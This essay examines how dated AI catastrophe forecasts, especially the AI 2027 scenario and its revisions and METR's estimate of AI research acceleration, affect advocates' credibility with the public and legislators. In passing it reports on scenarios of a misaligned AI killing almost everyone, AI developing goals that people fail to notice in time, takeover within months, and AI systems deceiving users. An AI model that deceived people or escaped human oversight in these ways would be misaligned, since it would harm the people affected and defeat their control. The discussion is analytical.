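A fixed date helped the year-2000 effort because every company knew when it had to finish. But that date came from the calendar, while Miller, Ehrlich and Simon gave estimates, as AI forecasters do. An advocate who wants a deadline to motivate people may do better to use one that is certain to arrive, such as a vote in a legislature, than to rely on the estimated arrival of a dangerous system.

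A cause seems to depend more on independent evidence than on its forecasters' record. Climate change remained a major political issue after dozens of failed catastrophe dates because anyone could see that average temperatures kept rising. Miller's movement had no comparable evidence. But evidence that a problem is real doesn't support a particular date. Ehrlich could point to hungry people, and von Foerster to a curve that fitted two thousand years of data, yet both were badly wrong about what would happen next.

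Setting a new date persuaded followers more than outsiders. It revived the Millerites for a few months, but exposed them to more ridicule from their neighbours. Miller and Ehrlich both attracted attention by sounding certain, but Miller died in disgrace, while Ehrlich was still a celebrated scientist when he died. One difference is that Ehrlich could rely on a respected profession and a wider environmental argument. The six cases differ in too many ways to establish which factor mattered most, so they can only suggest what to look for in the case of AI.

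### Is AI another technology panic?

At the *New York Times* DealBook Summit in December 2024, the investor Sarah Guo said people had once considered everything from trains to electricity "the end of the world". Kevin Roose, the journalist moderating the discussion, said AI safety advocates had a crying-wolf problem because companies kept releasing systems that didn't end the world.

Guo's examples are weak. Victorian doctors worried that the shaking and speed of trains could drive passengers insane, and New Yorkers demanded safer wiring after a lineman died on the overhead cables in 1889. These were fears of local harm, and the second was justified. In 2008, when a lawsuit claimed that the Large Hadron Collider might create a black hole that would swallow the earth, physicists overwhelmingly agreed that it was safe. AI is different because many leading researchers are worried, and there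 is no comparable consensus to reassure the public.

This reply deals with trains and colliders but not with Ehrlich or von Foerster. Ehrlich was a respected scientist with much expert and official support, and von Foerster published in one of the world's leading journals. Expert concern is a good reason to examine a warning, but experts have raised alarms that proved wrong as well as corrected popular panics. Population growth is therefore a better comparison for AI than railways.

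Roose's complaint depends on what advocates predicted. The 2023 open letter calling for a pause and the CAIS statement on extinction gave no date for a catastrophe. That same year, Geoffrey Hinton expected AI smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, a range that ends in 2043. Critics also cite OpenAI's 2019 decision to delay the full release of GPT-2, an early language model, but the company's concern was misinformation and other misuse rather than a global catastrophe.

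Safety tests for AI systems above a certain level of computing power can be worthwhile even when harm is unlikely, but critics sometimes treat a proposal to regulate such systems as a prediction that any of them will be catastrophic. Some campaigners did propose strict controls on models no more powerful than ones already in use without disaster. Those proposals weren't failed forecasts, but they left a similar impression. Few predicted dates for an AI catastrophe have passed, partly because many of the best-known forecasts still have years to run.

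### The forecasts people remember

These cases are famous largely because the forecasts failed. In 1811 Ethan Smith, a minister in the town where Miller once lived, predicted that the world would end in 1866, but he had no mass movement and hardly anyone remembers him. A list like this one therefore overrepresents failed dates that attracted crowds and exaggerates how much damage a typical missed date does.

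Warnings that came true are missing for a different reason. People remember them as part of the history of the problem rather than as prophecies. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert forecast that American oil production would peak between 1965 and 1970. It peaked in 1970 and did not exceed that level until shale drilling raised it nearly half a century later. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer. British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to phase the gases out.

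Like the year-2000 repairs, the ozone agreement prevented most of the harm, yet few people call the ozone warning a false alarm, most likely because part of the harm became visible before governments acted. If so, an AI warning that leads to effective regulation will be easier to defend afterwards when the public has already seen smaller incidents of the same kind.

People can only ever observe forecasts of human extinction failing, however large the risk was, as Rode says of apocalyptic forecasts in general. This selection effect makes the unbroken run of failures poor evidence that extinction is unlikely. It does not excuse bad reasoning, since a reader can still check Miller's arithmetic or the assumptions behind an AI timeline. It also does not apply to Ehrlich's forecasts, because billions of people would have survived to see them come true.

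## The AI 2027 forecast and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known alarming forecast about AI, is a detailed story of how AI might develop from mid-2025 onwards. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, and they published it on April 3, 2025. They also publish regular scores of how the forecast is doing, which Miller and Ehrlich never did for theirs. This makes it a good test of how predicting a near date affects a speaker's credibility.

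### What the authors predicted

In the story, companies in mid-2025 sell AI assistants that can order a meal or open a spreadsheet but often bungle the task. Late that year a fictional company, OpenBrain, is building the world's biggest data centres to train a model with about 200 times as much computation as GPT-4. During 2027, AI takes over the company's programming and then its research, and superintelligence arrives by the end of the year. The story has two endings. In one, the race between companies and countries continues, and a misaligned AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and makes its AI safer, and humanity survives.

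The authors wrote that they aimed for accuracy and that the story was not a recommendation. They collected feedback from more than 100 people, ran about 25 exercises in which players acted out possible futures, and offered prizes for the best rival scenarios. In an earlier forecast, from August 2021, Kokotajlo had correctly predicted sweeping controls on AI chip exports and training runs costing $100 million, though he got many other things wrong.

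AI 2027 treated 2027 as the most likely year for AGI, but its authors' median estimates were somewhat later. They said so in a footnote when the story was published, and Kokotajlo repeated it in interviews. On November 22, 2025, more than seven months after publication, they added a note to the main text "to prevent misunderstandings", but by then most readers had already seen the title without it.

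### Later dates, then earlier ones

The AI Futures Project forecasts several milestones, and comparing dates for different milestones can make it look as if the group has changed its mind. The earliest is the Automated Coder, reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Next comes the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), followed by AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A forecaster can therefore expect an Automated Coder in 2027 and a SAR in 2028 without contradiction.

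The dates moved later during 2025. In mid-2025, Kokotajlo gave even odds of AGI by the end of 2028 and said his timelines had lengthened by about a year over the previous year. By early 2026, his median forecast for AI that matches top experts was 2030. Some of the shift from 2028 to 2030 may reflect a stricter definition.

In February 2026 the group scored the story's predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared each quantity's actual rate of change with its rate in the story. Overall, the quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and most of the qualitative descriptions were on schedule. In July, with more data, the group raised the 65% figure to about 75%.

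Individual predictions did much better or worse than that. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.

Scoring also took some judgement. One prediction concerned the length of coding task that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Progress ran at 104% of the pace implied by the group's model but only 66% of the pace on its published graph, which contained an error. A reader would reasonably hold the group to the graph. Lifland and Kokotajlo chose a strict scoring method, although people who mark their own forecasts may be lenient. Their method gave 65%, while a simple average of all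 the predictions would have given 75%.

A slower pace delays distant events more than near ones. The story's takeoff, from full automation of coding to superintelligence, begins about 21 months after publication and ends after about 33. At 0.65 times that pace, it would begin after 32 months and end after 51, running from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it adjusted the estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

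By April the dates were moving earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) is subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" The length of coding task that AI could complete was doubling faster than the authors had thought. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of what an Automated Coder would have to do, from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year.

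The next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), came out in August. The table shows each forecaster's median date for the Automated Coder only.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

One of the methods in the August update is simple enough to work through by hand. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers at leading companies twice as fast. He thought the extra speed, meaning the multiple minus one, was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The extra speed therefore had to grow from 1 to 19:

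months to go = 5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 21

That gives May 2028. But surveys of Anthropic's staff implied a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. A doubling time of seven months would push it back to early 2029. Nobody can measure the doubling time precisely enough to choose between those dates, so the forecasters' ranges were wide. Lifland's middle 80% ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

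Lifland and colleagues also found in August that events were moving at 70–90% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, which left the world roughly two to five months behind it 16 months after publication. Three methods had produced similar forecasts for when the Automated Coder would arrive, and the group wrote that it felt "somewhat more confident".

Less than three months later, on November 10, Lifland and colleagues announced that they all now expected a SAR in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development substantially. The earlier forecast's models had given such a shift a very low probability. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected a SAR sooner than his colleagues did, had given only a 50% chance of one before 2029. The announcement's title said that the intelligence explosion would apparently happen in 2027 "after all".

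### The estimate that changed the forecast

The biggest reason for the change was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent more than 11 weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on test results, computing power and staff numbers.

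METR used an index that combines models' scores on many tests into one number. A chart in 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) shows the index rising by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, or 1.9 times as fast. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

The AI Futures Project calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. A rough check gives about the same figure: the index was growing 90% faster than before, and 80% of that increase is 72%, so AI alone would account for a rate of about 1.72 times the earlier one. Under the group's most aggressive model in August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. AI research in *AI 2027* doesn't reach that speed until five months later, so the world was ahead of the scenario on this measure, though it had been behind on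 most measures in August.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why a speed-up of 1.7 would take a far larger increase in researchers' productivity. Models improve through more computing power as well as better ideas. If each normally contributes half and only the ideas speed up, ideas have to come three times as fast to double the rate of improvement. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where computing power matters as much as labour, getting ideas three times as fast takes nine times the labour. After allowing for good ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra suggested that AI might be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

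Outsiders can't check the central finding. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's text, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help its competitors, which is a legitimate reason, but the removals leave the public relying on the judgement of METR, which depends on AI companies for access. METR does not accept payment for such work, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

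The published numbers are also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 1.9 runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. If AI were responsible for 80% of that acceleration too, the AI-driven speed-up would be only about 1.3. That is at the top of the range the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The tests measure well-specified tasks with checkable answers, and progress on vaguer work may be slower.

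*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) raises two further objections. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic probably sped up partly by giving its researchers more computing power for experiments, in which case less of the speedup came from AI. He also points out that METR studied the automation of AI research, while people with long timelines mostly doubt the next step. They expect that AI that is superhuman at AI research will still lack the data to master other kinds of work. METR's evidence doesn't address that, so it supports the forecast of a SAR much better than the forecast of AI that can do all white-collar work.

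The AI Futures Project extrapolated several trends in different ways, and most of the results fell between July 2027 and mid-2028. It also went back to its main model, which simulates many possible futures, and kept only those in which AI speeds up research as much as METR estimated. The median date for a SAR in these futures was February 2027. That figure deserves less weight than the others because it comes from the small fraction of simulations that had matched events, in a model that the group had just found to be wrong for reasons it had not yet worked out. Lifland and colleagues warned that they had published quickly and might have made errors, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusion.

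### How other forecasters did

Being a few months too early is a small error compared with the errors in most other forecasts of AI progress. Todd's October 2026 scorecard gives examples. In 2025, as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, he predicted that the best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would reach 32% by the end of 2026. That was higher than most people's forecasts, but the best score reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

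Todd calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts he looked at. In the story, the largest AI company has annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026. Anthropic's actual figure that month was around $65 billion. Todd adds that the scenario showed the authors' most likely path, which was faster than their median expectation. By that standard, their median expectations for 2025 and 2026 were closer to the truth than the story was. But Todd's verdict is not independent, because it relies on the group's own estimate that the world was moving 70–90% as fast as the story.

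His title also overstates how badly everyone did. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey that asked people to predict AI test scores for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The forecasts were 20 points too low on Cybench, a hacking test, and seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified, where the *AI 2027* forecast was also too high. People who follow AI closely can apparently predict its progress a year ahead fairly well. The larger errors in Todd's scorecard come mostly from longer-range forecasts or from people who follow AI less closely.

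Forecasters who are right about the speed of AI progress can also be wrong about its economic effects. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now. A worker who has kept their job and knows nobody who has lost one may think the alarmists were wrong, even though the alarmists predicted the technology better than almost anyone.

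### The argument over the title

Some of the sharpest criticism of the title came from people who share the authors' fears. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, said that naming the year gave up credibility in 2027 for short-term gains, to the detriment of more cooperative people. He had not objected beforehand because he thought objecting would have no effect. Kokotajlo replied that the authors had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project and would probably have changed the title if he had complained. Yudkowsky accepted that he might have made a mistake.

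Kokotajlo also described how the authors chose the title. In an internal survey, his first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like" and his second was "Crunchtime 2027". His third, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", didn't include a year, and he now thinks it is the only one of the three that would have been better than "AI 2027". Earlier discussions had persuaded him that the title should be short and include the number 27. The authors evidently considered how the title would sound, although they said their goal was accuracy.

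A harsher suspicion is that the date in *AI 2027* was chosen to frighten people. When Valentine proposed checking in 2028 whether fears of AI doom still made sense, the discussion turned to whether the *AI 2027* timeline was sincere. Kokotajlo answered that he had honestly thought it was that short. His later behaviour supports him. He moved his date back in 2025, and in early 2026 he published a score showing that events were moving more slowly than the scenario had predicted. Someone who mainly wanted to scare people would have had little reason to do either.

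Even a sincere title can mislead, so honesty doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky's criticism. Valentine argued that most people treat a 10% chance of catastrophe either as "it won't happen" or as "it will". A famous scenario set in 2027 may therefore have moved readers straight from one belief to the other. Valentine expected that by 2028 people would either have forgotten *AI 2027* or be citing its failure as a reason to dismiss better-supported warnings.

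Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, defended naming the date. He argued that people who believe the danger is close should say so loudly, so that others can respond with suitable urgency and correct them if nothing happens. Other defenders said a blander title would have attracted far less attention. That is plausible, but nobody tested alternative titles on the public, so we can't know how many readers the year in the title attracted.

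The computer scientist Boaz Barak thought the timelines were too aggressive but told the authors not to worry much about the title. He argued that if AI is clearly no longer a normal technology by the end of 2027, nobody will hold the year against them, and if it still looks like one, the title "AI 2029" would not have spared them criticism either. This seems right about people who follow AI, but less convincing about a legislator who remembers only the title and the year, and who may not agree with experts about what counts as normal.

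Even if the authors had left out a date, they might still have been held to one, because listeners can work out a rough date from a speaker's other remarks. Yudkowsky says he has always declined to give timelines, but another participant in the argument pointed out that he had bet on the world ending by 2030 and had tweeted that today's children might not live to see kindergarten.

### Reactions to the revisions

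No published survey appears to have measured whether public trust in the authors has changed since April 2025. The available evidence is how journalists and other commentators responded.

Critics found fault with revisions in both directions. When the dates moved later, several newspapers exaggerated the change. When the dates moved earlier, 新智元, a Chinese technology outlet, ran a headline saying roughly that a former OpenAI researcher had changed his tune. Mowshowitz, a blogger who expects AI to be extremely dangerous, was surprised that METR's estimate had surprised so many people, because employees of AI companies had been saying much the same for months. He wrote that anyone making a major change had previously made a mistake. Tadepalli, who first endorsed METR's conclusions and later grew less comfortable with them, thought people were changing their minds too quickly.

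The authors deserve some credit for moving the date both earlier and later, but the size of the last change is a problem. Outcomes that a well-calibrated forecaster gives less than a 4% chance should happen less than once in 25 tries. If METR is right, the group's models were badly wrong just after it reported being more confident. A listener could reasonably conclude that the November forecast might look just as wrong by spring, in either direction.

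Events should keep turning out milder than an alarmist predicts, but here the evidence was more alarming than the forecast, so the error does not suggest a habit of exaggerating. Kokotajlo wrote on X that he felt fear, sadness and anger, which is closer to how Wennerberg thinks someone who believed such a forecast would sound.

The November update also put more of the group's reputation at risk, because it called a SAR "likely" in 2027. Until then, the authors could fairly say that a 2027 without a SAR would be only weak evidence against them. If "likely" means 70% and the year ends without a SAR, the listener from the earlier example, who has 60% trust and suspects a tenfold exaggeration, should drop to about 33% trust (0.18 ÷ 0.55). A missed 20% claim would have lowered that trust only to 55%.

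That calculation assumes the listener can tell whether a SAR has arrived, which may be difficult. The definition depends on what a company would prefer to do with its staff, and the best evidence is inside the company. METR needed 11 weeks of access to estimate how much AI was speeding up research, and could not publish most of what it relied on. In January 2028 the group and its critics could still disagree about whether the prediction came true, particularly if a company has slowed down for safety reasons and people dispute whether the slowdown was substantial.

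The press is already simplifying the new forecast. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported for a defence audience that experts say superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". The headline is hedged and compatible with the group's 35–65% chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028, but it omits the condition that development continues without a deliberate slowdown.

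### Capabilities and catastrophe

The forecast's record so far covers AI capabilities and revenue. Nobody can yet score the part of *AI 2027* that makes it alarming, because the extinction in the story happens in 2030 and in only one of its two endings. The forecast of catastrophe also depends on claims unrelated to the speed of AI progress, such as that a highly capable AI will develop goals its makers don't want and that people won't notice in time to stop it.

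A good record of forecasting AI capabilities does little to establish how dangerous AI will be. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives a 35% chance of a SAR in 2027 and a 10% chance that a SAR would lead to catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe by that route is 3.5%. If new evidence doubles the first figure to 70%, the chance of catastrophe rises to 7%, so faster progress is a real reason for more concern. But the 10% estimate is as uncertain as before. A sceptic who puts it at 0.1% can accept all of the AI Futures Project's dates and still think the danger is very small.

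METR assessed the speed of AI progress separately from the risk of catastrophe. On the day it published its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, it also released *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but thought that these models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator can therefore believe both that AI is improving about twice as fast as before and that the systems of a few months ago were unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

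Other people have started to attach near dates to the catastrophe itself. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, said in November that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Christiano was describing a risk, so a year without a takeover wouldn't prove him wrong. But the end of that year would be the first deadline that many listeners could check for themselves, without test scores or access to a company's files.

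## What moves legislators, and in which direction

Unlike most voters, a legislator can respond to a warning by demanding a hearing, amending a bill or questioning a minister. But legislators have very little time for each warning, and they depend on staff and voters who may have other priorities.

### Too many messages, too few staff

Americans send Congress more than 81 million emails, calls and other messages a year, according to congressional testimony by Noveck (2025). That is about 600 for each member every working day, and the number of staff has been shrinking. British MPs typically have three to five staff, many of whom mainly deal with constituents' problems, according to Leticia García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. García Martínez briefs lawmakers for ControlAI, which campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligence. About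 80–85% of the parliamentarians at these briefings were only somewhat familiar with AI, and mostly knew it from using chatbots for simple tasks.

Congressional aides sometimes come to the policy analyst Samuel Hammond with no instructions except that their boss "wants to do something on AI", according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. These aides have to rely on whoever already has a draft, which may be a safety campaigner or an AI company's lobbyist.

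Some voters also matter more to legislators than others. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) reports that American state legislators respond to national politicians and to their own constituents, especially politically active partisans. A small rise in worry about AI among people who rarely vote would give legislators little reason to take up the issue.

Legislators also learn from one another. In an experiment that the Niskanen Center describes, the researcher Adam Zelizer met about 75 members of a southern state legislature and randomly varied the information they received about real bills. Legislators take cues from their best-informed colleagues, so a briefing can influence those who didn't attend.

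### Why alarm fades without a proposal

*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon, explains why legislatures suddenly act on some problems they have ignored for years. Kingdon described three streams that mostly run separately: problems that compete for attention, proposals that specialists develop, and political conditions such as the public mood or a change of government. When the streams meet, a policy window opens, and a proposal that had no chance a month earlier may pass. The window may close within weeks if the event that opened it leaves the news, or if officials feel they have done enough. Kingdon argued that advocates therefore have to be ready when it opens.

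An alarming date gives legislators another problem to consider, but not a bill or the majority to pass it. When Jacob Coxon's warning drew more than 150 million views in September 2026, Fortune complained that he had not said what anyone should do about it.

In a 1972 essay on the environmental movement, the economist Anthony Downs described how public alarm usually rises and fades. In his issue-attention cycle, experts worry about a problem before the public notices it. A dramatic event then causes alarm and enthusiasm for a quick solution. People later realise how much a solution would cost and that some of them benefit from the problem. Interest declines as they become bored or discouraged, or avoid thinking about the subject because it feels too threatening, which is a form of fear control. Finally, another issue replaces it, although agencies created during the alarm usually survive.

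The alarm about AI in 2023 produced such agencies. Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes that year, and both still exist, but neither has "safety" in its name any more. AI may not follow the rest of Downs's cycle, because new systems and incidents keep bringing it back into the news. Advocates may therefore get several opportunities, though each could be brief.

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff) studies an earlier period, using a survey of 129 American state legislators and four case studies of state AI laws from 2019 to 2022. Both parties supported many early laws because neither had settled views on AI. Advocates also learned to place AI bills in whichever policy area was least controversial, which the paper calls "subsystem shopping". Cooperation became harder as lobbyists organised, the parties connected AI to their existing disputes,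 and legislators moved from gentle measures to stricter ones. Only about 2% of the legislators contacted answered the survey, but the findings suggest that advocates who wait for alarm to peak may find the parties have already taken sides.

### What policymakers already believe

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) surveyed 524 officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. The proportion who wanted the government to regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, although 52% felt inadequately informed. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and using or hearing about it may have changed more minds than any forecast did. But the pause letter and the CAIS statement on extinction also appeared in 2023, and the survey can't separate the effects of the three.

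Across both years, 80% of the officials supported stricter data privacy rules and 72% supported rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair. A majority opposed a universal basic income. The officials seem to have preferred familiar policies, which is a problem for anyone who wants them to support something new, such as an international halt.

Only 23% of British MPs felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society, according to Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023). In the United States, support for regulation did not make people in Congress expect a law. In a Punchbowl News survey on Capitol Hill, apparently from early 2024, 13% thought Congress was likely to regulate AI that year, while 82% expected it to reauthorise the Federal Aviation Administration. The aviation bill had an undisputed deadline because the agency's legal authority was about to expire.

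A more recent survey reached people who had thought much harder about AI. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) surveyed American national security practitioners, including former under secretaries and retired senior officers. Their median best guess for when AGI would arrive was 2032. Forty percent saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10 million people by 2050. Sixty-one percent put the chance of a catastrophe at or above the level they would accept for the sake of American leadership in AI.

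These people believed the date was near and the danger serious. Yet IST notes that although they strongly agreed mandatory regulation was needed, this had not led to broad public calls for it. IST doesn't say why, but serving officials may fear for their careers and former officials for their reputations. So advocates who convince policymakers in private still have to get them to say so in public.

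The survey had only 111 respondents and received support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think* (Mauro, 2026), a summary by the report's lead author, also overstates one of the findings. It describes respondents as "very confident" that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, but 33% expected this.

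### ControlAI's meetings with British lawmakers

ControlAI has published the most detailed account of warning lawmakers about extinction from AI. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, ControlAI's García Martínez briefed more than 70 members of the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. One in three agreed to support the campaign publicly. García Martínez used public support to judge the briefings because parliamentarians are usually too polite to say when a meeting wasn't useful.

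*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza, reports that the campaign had 125 supporters by May 5, 2026, after more than 160 meetings. Of them, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. About 48.5% of the politicians who had not signed before their meeting did so afterward. If there were 160 meetings, each with one such politician, they would account for about 78 signatures, and the other 47 or so would have come some other way, such as by email.

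The lawmakers signed a short statement saying that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called extinction risk a global priority, and that superintelligent AI would threaten national and global security. It asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. They signed even though parliamentary staff had told ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". But signing was less risky than it sounds, because the statement attributes the extinction warning to experts and asks for something the government had already promised. ControlAI now seeks a ban on superintelligence, which the statement doesn't mention, so the number of signatories doesn't show how many lawmakers would vote for a ban.

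The report on the campaign is not independent. lgonza and a co-author belong to the Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and includes some of its staff. They disclose these ties and say that ControlAI was given the chance to comment on their draft. They conclude that the campaign is among the fastest and most efficient in recent British politics, and recommend giving it more money.

That conclusion depends on which legislators are counted. They compare ControlAI's supporters in four legislatures with those of other campaigns, some of which counted only MPs. The table below uses their figures but counts only MPs.

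| Campaign | MPs who signed | Duration | MPs per year | What they supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | About 46 | 16 months | About 35 | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI |
| Zero Hour | 192 | 5.5 years | About 35 | A climate and nature bill |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 12 months | 87 | A referendum on EU membership |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | 412 | 3.5 years | About 118 | A parliamentary motion for a climate law |

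By this measure ControlAI was no faster than Zero Hour and much slower than the other two. lgonza counts from December 2024, but García Martínez writes in *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat* that the briefings began in September, which would lower ControlAI's rate to about 28 MPs a year. ControlAI still did well for a campaign with about three full-time staff, no parliamentary contacts and a subject most MPs had barely heard of. The public already knew about climate campaigners' cause when they started, and Eurosceptic MPs had wanted a referendum for years.

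Signatures have led to some parliamentary action. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and ControlAI supporter, tabled an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored the amendment, which would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. In Kingdon's terms, Sobel used a window that was already open, since the government wanted its bill to pass. Sobel has also introduced a ControlAI private member's bill to prevent the development of superintelligence, but Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out that such bills very rarely become law, because Parliament has so little time for them.

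Ministers control most of that time, and they mainly hear from the industry. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with AI companies and their allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. Meeting companies is part of a minister's job, so the count doesn't prove undue influence. But the companies are talking to people who can introduce a law with a good chance of passing, while ControlAI has mostly persuaded people who can ask for one. When peers asked about superintelligence in January 2026, they were told that its definition and feasibility were still under debate (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

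### Stories, incidents and dates

None of the talking points García Martínez recommends is a date. The most useful was a list of the experts and company heads who had signed the CAIS statement, because parliamentarians had no reason to take a campaigner's word for the danger. Some suspected the company heads of hyping AI to attract investment. García Martínez would answer that independent scientists had signed too, and that some employees had given up valuable shares to speak out. Opinion polls, newspaper articles and examples of AI systems deceiving their users also helped. One aide's main experience of AI was that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes", and the examples of deception gave people with that impression a reason to reconsider.

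Halfway through one briefing, a parliamentarian interrupted to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" García Martínez has suggested practical next steps earlier in meetings ever since. The story supports the idea that alarming claims need to come with a remedy, but García Martínez didn't compare meetings with and without one. The higher success rate in 2026 could also be due to practice, growing support among colleagues, or news about AI.

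*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023), the best experiment on legislators, tested the effects of stories and expert information, not timeline claims. Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to email about 7,300 American state legislators in late 2021, inviting them all to a webinar on AI. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, and others gave expert information. A control group received only basic information about the think tank. Expert information increased engagement by 28% over the control group, and stories increased it by 34%. Emails about ethics worked as well as emails about economics.

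Engagement meant clicking on a story or fact sheet, or registering for or attending the webinar. A legislator can click a link without changing a vote, and the researchers didn't test stories about extinction. Still, the result is encouraging for advocates who have a real incident to describe. *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) adds that legislators in states without an AI law engaged more, while those in poorly staffed legislatures engaged less. The lawmakers with the fewest other sources of information may therefore be the hardest to reach.

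Legislators often bring up concrete harms themselves. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, describes a House roundtable in April 2026 where one legislator asked about federal workers entering sensitive data into chatbots and another asked about AI-generated pornography. In September, sponsors of state laws on frontier AI called reports of AI agents hacking companies a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). They had passed their laws before those reports, so the incidents can't have first persuaded them.

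No published experiment appears to have given legislators the same AI warning with different timelines. Running one would be fairly easy, since Schiff and Schiff have shown that researchers can randomise emails to every state legislator in the country. The experiment should also record which remedy each legislator wants, because a frightened legislator may choose one that makes the danger worse.

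### Do warnings attract investors?

Someone who expects powerful AI in two years, but doesn't expect it to be dangerous, has a good reason to buy shares in the companies building it. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that when insiders warn of extinction, they are really saying that their work "demands unprecedented investment". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes the most direct claim that such warnings bring in investment. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he accepts that Coxon accurately described what people at AI companies believe, but argues that a decade of "Doomer" talk has mainly made those companies richer and more powerful, and that venture capitalists "toss in billions more" every time someone warns that AI will kill everyone.

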